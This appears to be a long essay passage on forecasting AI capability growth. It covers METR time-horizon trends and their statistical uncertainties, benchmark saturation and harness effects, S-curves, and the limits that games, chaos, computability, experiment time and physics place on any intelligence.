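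A forecast depends on which of these doubling times it uses. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every 196 days for two years gives about 160 hours, or four working weeks. Doubling every 89 days gives about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years.

Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the test. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). Estimates fell for the older models in this group and rose for the recent ones, which made the trend steeper. Most of the new estimates lay within the error margins of the old ones, so shifts too small to matter for any one model were enough to change the trend.

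In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five or six weeks of progress at four months per doubling.

How far could errors in the human times distort the picture? ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less secure:

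- Counting the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28–47%, because a task that defeats many people is harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

If METR's testers were all half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would come out twice as long, and the line would shift upwards without becoming steeper. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times would then understate how hard the long tasks are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

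Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the 2-to-30-minute range lies between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40, so the growth between them probably overstates how much the models improved. Growth after o1 is not inflated in this way. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential rise itself.

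### Above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The longest tasks take people about that long, so a model that completes most of them has few failures. The fitted curve needs failures as well as successes to locate the limit of a model's ability, and when there are few failures, a few lucky or unlucky runs can shift the curve a long way. *How to game the METR plot* described the same weakness at a shorter length, where only 14 tasks covered a range that mattered for the models of the time, and one or two extra successes raised the horizon significantly.

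METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

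METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

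Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results fit premise 5 of the case for calm, that progress has so far been fastest where a program can check the answer.

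### From test tasks to real work

The tasks on METR's original chart are tidier than most work. Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is that a program scores every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges the problem with the tasks, and found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

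METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend is limited to software by applying a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Time horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

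AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research work, which can be compared directly with extrapolations from METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used these results to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

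Some of that gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the task, whereas a company's researchers already know their own code and, by one estimate, can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could easily explain. But tenfold is the top of the estimated range, so the remaining gap may be larger.

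How much the gap between test scores and real work matters depends on whether it is growing. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, as test scores do, it would stay about 20 months behind them. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly and that the gap widens every month. AI is still getting better at real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI's success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Eight months of data from one company is too little to show yet whether the gap will stay the same or widen.

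### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built a different long-run measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C even though they never took the same test. Epoch can therefore stop using a test once every new model passes it, without breaking the series.

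The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that growth after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra averaged about 16 points a year, so on this measure the faster pace continued but did not accelerate further.

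An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. The zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 19% higher score does not make it 19% more capable than GPT-4. Naam relates the points to METR's 80% time horizon with a rule of thumb: among the models METR has measured, about five points went with one doubling of the horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months, which matches the later readings of METR's trend. The match gives less support than two independent measurements would, since the rule comes from the same models and many of the same kinds of test.

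A trend drawn from public releases can also miss a change of pace until companies release the models that show it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks that reading fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

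### When a test is exhausted

AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it in 14 months. When Epoch AI launched the tier, the hardest in its set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%), then solved the remaining one. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the problems to be useful for comparing them.

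The two scores are not quite comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. A model that answers a faulty problem correctly may get no credit, so the highest attainable score on the old set may have been well below 100%. Errors like these can make scores stop rising even while models are still improving.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test consists of small interactive environments whose rules and goal the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

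The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model the current state of the environment, carries out the model's chosen action and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. Access to earlier play matters in a long game because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

- The Standard harness is the same whichever company made the model. Astra scored 62.7% with it, and the foundation treats this as the like-for-like figure.
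- The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use its own company's tools for managing what it remembers. With the tools that OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9%.

Changing the harness added 37 points in a day, more than the 32-point gap between Opus 5 in July and Astra on the Standard harness six weeks later. Using the Standard harness removes one source of confusion when comparing models over time. The higher figure is the better guide to what a person could do with Astra, because users will give a model whatever software makes it work best.

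A test score can't exceed 100%, however capable the model is. A model that scores 99.9% may have just enough ability to pass or far more than enough, and a successor ten times better could gain at most a tenth of a point. The score therefore doesn't measure the limit of the model's ability. A harder test can still reveal room for improvement: Astra solved all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 2 of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Scores that level off near 100% are evidence of a limit to AI only if scores on harder tests of the same ability level off too.

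### The same progress on different scales

Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year and plays every year against an opponent that never changes. They start level. Ignoring draws, the Elo formula gives these results:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

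Every column describes the same program and the same games, but the shape of the trend depends on the measure. The program's Elo rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, by about 33% a year. Its chance of winning levels off, rising by less than one percentage point over the last eight years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses chess to argue that whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. People sometimes contrast the steady, linear progress of chess programs with exponential progress elsewhere, but chess progress looks linear only because Elo is the logarithm of something that grows exponentially. There is no agreed unit of intelligence that could settle which scale is the natural one, so any claim that AI progress is exponential or levelling off must name the quantity being measured.

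Small gains in reliability can make a time horizon much longer. Ord compares time horizons with the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If any single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is roughly one half. At 99.9% per step, the horizon is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,931. Less than one percentage point of extra accuracy therefore makes the horizon a hundred times longer. At 100%, the model never fails and its horizon is infinite.

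This arithmetic is simplified, because real models can notice and correct their mistakes. But it shows that a model's time horizon could jump to infinity just because its reliability reached 100% on one kind of task. Ord adds that such a model might still be poor at creative work, learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job. Other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

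A steep curve in time horizons is weak evidence that AI can become boundlessly intelligent. But an improvement from 99% to 99.99% accuracy per step, which looks like a plateau on an accuracy chart, can make the difference between an agent that breaks down after an hour and one that finishes a long job unsupervised. The curve has yet another shape on OpenAI's preferred measure, log-perplexity, which is the average error in predicting text.

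### Exponential growth or an S-curve

The logistic curve is the standard formula for the S-shaped growth that a ceiling produces. A simple version starts at 1:

A(t) = K·e^(kt) / (K + e^(kt) − 1)

A(t) is capability at time t, k sets the speed of growth and K is the ceiling. Early on, e^(kt) is tiny compared with K, so the K in the numerator nearly cancels the sum in the denominator, and A(t) is almost exactly e^(kt), a pure exponential. Much later, e^(kt) is far larger than K, and A(t) levels off just below K. The next table gives time in doublings of the pure exponential.

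| Doublings | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.04 | 31.999 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five doublings, a system that will soon level off at 1,000 times its starting level is only 3% behind one with no ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the gap is 0.003%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 58% below the central estimate to 450% above it, so measurements this uncertain could not reveal either ceiling.

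The curve's shortfall from the pure exponential is almost equal to the share of the ceiling that the system has reached. A system at 3% of its ceiling is about 3% behind the exponential, and one at 20% is about 20% behind. An observer who has only the curve to go on, and can notice only a 20% shortfall, therefore can't detect the ceiling until the system is about a fifth of the way there. At that point the pure exponential would cross the ceiling in two more doublings, which is eight months at four months per doubling.

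Measuring many models partly cancels out random errors, but not errors that push all the recent models in the same direction. METR's March correction addressed an error of this kind. It lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less, which bends the trend in the same way an approaching ceiling would.

METR said it did not fit a logistic curve to its own data because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, when the data cover only the left-hand side of the curve. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date.

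That is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away. If the data would reveal a 20% shortfall and show none, this curve implies only that the ceiling is at least about five times the present level. The same data give just as little support to the view that growth will stop soon. Since a time horizon can become infinite at perfect reliability, a ceiling on AI capability need not appear as a ceiling on time horizons.

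Even a correctly identified S-curve might describe one method rather than the whole field. Suppose one method raises capability to 10 and stalls. A second, already improving by then, adds 100 before it stalls, and a third adds 1,000. The totals after each stage are 10, 110 and 1,110, roughly a tenfold rise from one stage to the next, so the overall trend looks exponential even though each method stalled.

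Language models have been through at least one such change. For years they improved mainly because developers trained larger models on more text. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which Lee calls its first reasoning model, and much of the later progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning started a new curve on top of the older one, the faster pace since 2024 could be the steep middle part of that curve, and growth could slow again as it flattens.

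When progress comes from a stack of methods, one method slowing down doesn't show that AI has peaked. But the next method may not arrive in time to keep growth going. In the example, growth stops at 1,110 if nobody finds a fourth method, and until the third begins to slow, the record looks the same whether or not a fourth exists.

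## Limits that hold for any intelligence

A growth curve with no visible bend gives little clue to where a ceiling lies, so anyone looking for a ceiling has to start from what could cause one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord lists six kinds at which AI might level off:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and would find some things impossible to predict.
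- Intelligence per unit of resource. The best programs on the best hardware still need energy and matter.
- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may waste computing power that another design would use well.
- Training data. People never write down much of what they know.
- An early stall. Weaknesses in the starting AI may stop the climb before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

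Limits on intelligence itself, and on intelligence per unit of resource, apply to every possible system. Inventions can change the limits of hardware, algorithms, data and starting design, because those depend on how people build AI.

Genewein and colleagues divide the limits on any superintelligence into six groups: basic physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of rearranging matter, ignorance, complexity and logic. They add that these limits seldom settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. A limit affects how much reason there is to worry only through how far it lies above the best human performance. This gap, called the headroom, can be small because people already do a task almost perfectly, or because the task is so hard that nothing could do it well.

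### Games with a known best result

Noughts and crosses leaves no room for superhuman play. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1), so a computer can work backwards from every finished game to classify each position. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and drawn otherwise. The empty grid is a draw, and most children learn to play well enough to get one.

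No future program, however intelligent, can do better than a draw at checkers against an opponent who follows Jonathan Schaeffer's solution. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) puts the number of possible positions at about 5 × 10²⁰. Schaeffer kept dozens of computers working for most of 18 years to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. His program had overtaken the best human players more than a decade before he finished the proof, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

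A game is weakly solved if mathematicians know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. It is strongly solved if they know such a strategy for every position that can arise, including those that follow a blunder. Draughts is weakly solved. *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports that Othello is too, and describes a program that never loses. The program looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty and then calculates the rest exactly.

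A program that never loses a solved game can still have room to get better at beating people. Nine Men's Morris, an old board game, is also a draw with perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a weakness in programs that follow only the game's strong solution. Such a program treats all drawn positions as equally good, so it tends to move into draws where one small mistake would lose, and it misses chances to put a fallible opponent in such positions.

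Nobody has solved chess or full-sized Go. For chess, researchers have built tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the correct moves in these positions sometimes look highly artificial. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with chess programs, which find strong moves when more pieces are on the board but usually offer no guarantee. The programs' scores can be badly wrong. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) reports that on a miniature board where perfect play gives a draw, an adapted version of the champion program Stockfish scored some drawn positions at up to +6, which normally means an easy win. Stockfish has improved a great deal since then.

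The many draws between top chess programs hint that the gap between them and perfect play is modest, but they are only a hint, because there is no perfect player to test the programs against. If perfect play in full chess is a draw, as most experts believe, a program might draw nine games in ten against a perfect player and lose the tenth. It would score 45%, which by the Elo formula would put it only 400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) = 35 points below the perfect player's rating. If it drew half the games and lost half, it would be 191 points below.

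Go normally has no draws because the rules give White an extra half point, so a better player's advantage keeps producing wins. Nobody has measured how far players are from perfect play in Go either, but the encirclement trick shows that even superhuman programs fall short of it. The best humans were much further away, as AlphaGo Zero's lead over them shows.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

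In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every D days, the forecast stays useful for

t = D × log₂(E / e)

days, where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the starting error adds the same number of days, however good the measurements already were.

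*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study, which found that forecast errors double every five days. At that rate, a forecast that starts with one-seventh of the tolerable error lasts log₂ 7 = 2.8 doublings, or 14 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add ten doublings, or 50 days. Forecasting the weather on a given day a year ahead would require measurements about 10²¹ times as precise as those behind the 14-day forecast.

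In the real atmosphere, better starting data appears to help less than the formula implies. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes simulations of 12 real cases in which researchers cut the starting uncertainty in steps, from its current size to a thousandth of that. Perfect starting data would have extended the forecasts by four to five days, and a tenfold cut in uncertainty achieved nearly all of this gain. A tenfold cut is 3.3 halvings, so each halving added between 1.2 and 1.5 days. By the formula, the further hundredfold cut should have added another eight to ten days, but it added almost nothing.

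The formula fails because the doubling time is shorter at smaller scales. Errors in a thundercloud grow much faster than errors in a storm system a thousand kilometres wide, and they spread from the small scale to the large. An article in Physics Today explains an argument made by Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect". Suppose a model is accurate for seven days and forecasters halve the size of its grid boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast, the finer grid adds 3.5 days rather than seven. If the same thing happens at every further halving, the next ones add 1.75 days, 0.875 days and so on, and the forecast never stays accurate for more than 14 days.

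This would be an absolute barrier that no finite improvement in measurement could push back. Lorenz meant the butterfly effect in this strong sense, according to *The real butterfly effect*. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the equations of fluid flow have this property, though atmospheric simulations suggest they do.

Work with AI has made the limit on weather forecasting less clear. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to work backwards from the weather of 2020 to the starting states that would have given the best forecasts. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But the search used the weather being forecast, so a forecaster could not have done it at the time. When they put the same starting states into a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21%, which suggests that many of the corrections were compensating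 for GraphCast's faults.

AI weather models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small and fast processes. The models learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather, but not the rapid errors they produce. When the team ran one model in hourly rather than daily steps, which brought in faster processes, something like the butterfly effect appeared and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

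Forecasters may be able to predict further ahead if they give up detail. Vonich and Hakim cite a result in which averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days, and climate averages remain predictable for much longer. Forecasts also have not yet reached the limit set by the butterfly effect. According to PreventionWeb's *AI meets its match*, errors in measuring the atmosphere currently limit them more. Forecasts of the weather on a particular day could probably be extended by days or a few weeks, but no amount of intelligence would extend them by years.

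It is sometimes possible to control what happens in a system without being able to predict it far ahead. If forecast errors double every day and a captain can tolerate errors eight times their initial size, a fresh measurement every three days is enough to keep a ship out of storms. A very capable AI could manage many chaotic situations in the same way, by acting in small steps, watching the results and correcting itself. Chaos limits it most when it has to commit to a plan far in advance.

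### Problems that no program can solve

Some questions have definite answers that no program can reliably find. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

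The argument applies to every AI that runs on a computer. It rules out a perfect general-purpose bug finder, because no single method can work for every program, but a very good one is still possible. Most useful programs are nothing like D, and programmers can often prove that a particular program stops, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Choosing among 50 projects by checking every combination means checking 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) of them, and each extra project doubles the work. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more projects in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems of this kind have no fast exact method, but nobody has proved it. The assumption that OpenAI claimed in October to have disproved is a related one.

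Draughts shows that such a limit can exist in theory but hardly matter in practice. Checking all 5 × 10²⁰ positions was out of reach. According to the blog post *Checkers (10^20 positions) Solved* (2007), Schaeffer's proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions. It needed so few because a proof doesn't have to consider every move by both players. For example, showing that Black can always avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of White's moves.

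In a game of ten moves with eight choices at each, there are 8¹⁰ possible games, about 1.07 billion. If Black has a fixed reply to each of White's moves, only White's five moves vary, which leaves 8⁵ = 32,768 games to check. A second check, with White's replies fixed, completes the proof that the game is a draw, for a total of 65,536 games. This reduction depends on guessing the good replies early, and a more capable system guesses better. Intelligence therefore helps most with problems that are too large to search exhaustively but have enough structure for good guesses to help.

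Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that complexity limits in general are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. A delivery company gains little from finding the shortest route if it can quickly find one that is 1% longer.

### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

If perfect play is the ceiling for a game, is there a ceiling for intelligence as a whole? The best-developed answer is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the authors of *From AGI to ASI*. It starts from a way of scoring any agent on every task that a computer could simulate:

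score of agent a = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(a, m)

The sum runs over all computable environments m. V(a, m) is the total reward the agent can expect in m, and K(m) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces m. Simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and discards or downgrades those that its observations contradict. Before each action, it considers all the possible futures under the remaining hypotheses and chooses the action with the best expected long-run result. It explores when it expects the knowledge to improve later results, and stops exploring once it has learned enough.

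Even AIXI would predict a fair coin flip correctly only half the time, and in an unfamiliar environment it would make mistakes until it had learned enough to tell the hypotheses apart. Averaged over all computable environments, it makes the fewest prediction errors of any agent, which puts an upper limit on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. A specialised program may still do better in a single environment.

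No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for each environment would mean solving the halting problem. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power, but crude approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues see the training of large language models as a limited approximation of the same ideal. They know of no theoretical obstacle that must stop it short of superintelligence, but they call the argument inconclusive.

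Two further objections limit what anyone can conclude from AIXI. First, the original theory treats the agent as separate from the world it reasons about, so the agent cannot take account of itself or of other agents like it, though researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this. Second, doing well on average over all computable worlds may have little to do with doing well in the actual one. A more basic problem for estimating headroom is that nobody has worked out how far humans fall below the maximum that AIXI defines.

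### Knowledge that takes time to collect

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how cells age. That takes experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

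Kelly expects simulations to help only up to a point. A simulation runs faster than the real thing because it leaves something out, and researchers have to check against reality, in real time, that the omission does not matter.

A simple example shows the limits on how much time intelligence can save. A laboratory has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain microbe. Each test can include any mixture of the compounds and takes a month to show whether the mixture kills the microbe.

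- Testing the compounds one after another could take 1,023 months, or 85 years.
- Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on finds the right one in ten months.
- Numbering the compounds in binary, and running ten tests side by side, one for each binary digit, finds it in one month. Each test contains the compounds whose number has a 1 in that place, so the ten answers spell out the number of the compound that works.

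Better thinking cuts the search from 85 years to a month. But a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidate compounds, so no experimenter can be sure of identifying the right one with fewer than ten tests, and nobody can get the answer in less than the month it takes the microbes to die. If drug development consisted of two years of thought followed by eight years of trials, instant thought would shorten it by only a fifth. Saving more time would require fewer or shorter trials.

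The delay therefore matters most in medicine, biology and any other field that follows people or societies over years. It matters little in mathematics, which needs no experiments, or in software, where an experiment may take a fraction of a second.

### Energy, distance and the ultimate computer

Computation uses energy, and physics sets a minimum. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

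E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that the logic gates in modern chips use a thousand to a million times as much for each switch. Computers that erased no information could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, since it applies only to steps that a machine cannot reverse.

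The gap looks much larger when measured for a language model. Producing one token, a piece of text three or four characters long, takes about 1.8 joules, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy needed to erase the roughly 12 bits of information assigned to it. Most of that gap comes from the around a trillion arithmetic operations the model does to choose each token, rather than from wasteful chips, and nobody knows how many of those operations a better design could do without. The thousandfold to millionfold gap for single gates is therefore the safer guide to what better hardware could achieve.

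Litowitz and colleagues quote the mathematician John von Neumann's 1950s estimate that each operation of a neuron uses about 10⁻¹⁰ joules. That is at least 30,000 times the energy a gate uses to switch, though a neuron does more in one operation, since it combines signals from thousands of others. At that energy per operation, the brain's 20 watts can power about 2 × 10¹¹ neuron operations a second. If each one affects several thousand connections, the total is around 10¹⁵ small events a second. A machine running on 20 watts at Landauer's minimum could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, several million times that number. An erased bit and a signal between neurons are not equivalent, so the ratio is only a rough sign of how far a machine could surpass the brain on the same power.

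Signals cannot travel faster than light, which moves at 300,000 kilometres a second. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, while the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. A nerve signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, a distance light covers three million times as fast. But light takes 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so an AI spread across the planet would take longer than a brain to get a message from one end to the other. It would have to work more like an organisation, with parts that do much of their thinking separately.

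The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 what a computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy yields 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Litowitz and colleagues round this to 10⁵¹ and estimate that such a machine could store at most 10³¹ bits in a litre.

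| | Physical limit | Present chips | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per basic step (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Signal speed (metres per second) | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ in fibre | up to about 100 |
| Basic steps per second | 10⁵¹ for one kilogram | about 10¹⁵ for one AI chip | 10¹¹ neuron operations, or about 10¹⁵ signals |

Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, which would be closer to a contained explosion than to a laptop. The 36 powers of ten between its speed and a present chip's show only that physics does not place a ceiling anywhere near the human level. Even that much extra speed would help little on some problems. If checking one combination took one operation, a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second could check every combination of about 75 projects in a year. Lloyd's computer could do the same for 194 projects.

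The supply of energy would limit even perfect machines. Ord points out that the sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that growth beyond the solar system would be slow. A civilisation spreading at a fixed speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time multiplies its resources by eight, whereas exponential growth keeps doubling at regular intervals. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI used about 65 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024 and cite a high projection of 326 for 2028, which is growth of about 50% a year. At that rate AI would need the entire output of the sun in roughly 95 years. The cost of power stations and chips will stop this growth long before it reaches any physical limit on intelligence.

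### Kelly's case against limitless intelligence

Kelly's essay is also the best-known statement of the view that superhuman AI is a myth. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, just as the tree of life is not a ladder. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a human overall. Because engineering involves trade-offs, he says, a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He also says that every physical quantity known to science is finite. He sees no evidence that intelligence is an exception, and asks how anyone knows that humans are not already at the limit.

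Much of this is right, as the uneven scores of current models show. Physics and mathematics give no reason to think that any ability can grow without limit.

But the argument for concern requires only that AI have a lot of room to surpass people in abilities that matter, even if intelligence is finite and has no single scale. A finite limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light, for example, is about 30 million times the pace of a sprinter. Kelly asks whether people are already at the limit, and in some dimensions they are not. They were not at the limit in Go, and they are nowhere near it in the speed of their nerve signals or the number of books they can read in a day.

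AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, accepts that an advanced system "wouldn't be infinitely intelligent", but expects it to far outperform people in fields such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. One reason it gives is that evolution cannot plan ahead and works under constraints that engineers don't face. Humans were the first generally intelligent design that worked, and there is no reason to expect that design to be close to the best possible. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is near the limit, but we can't tell from it how far away the limit is, and any estimate of how far AI could surpass people in strategy or persuasion is a guess.

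The trade-off argument is weaker for machines than for animals. A squirrel is stuck with one small brain. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, train some for special tasks and let the others use them, or give a general model access to a chess program. The combination may lose to the best specialist machine in every field and still beat the best person in each. Kelly doubts that any one entity will do everything better than people do. Even if he is right, a system that was no better than people at writing poetry could be dangerous because it was superhuman at breaking into computers.

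Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, only in the resources companies put into it. The rise in METR's time horizons has since made that claim outdated, at least on one measure.

### Where the headroom is

The limits bear very unevenly on different tasks.

| Task | Headroom above the best humans | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | None | People already play perfectly |
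| Calling a fair coin | None | There is nothing to learn |
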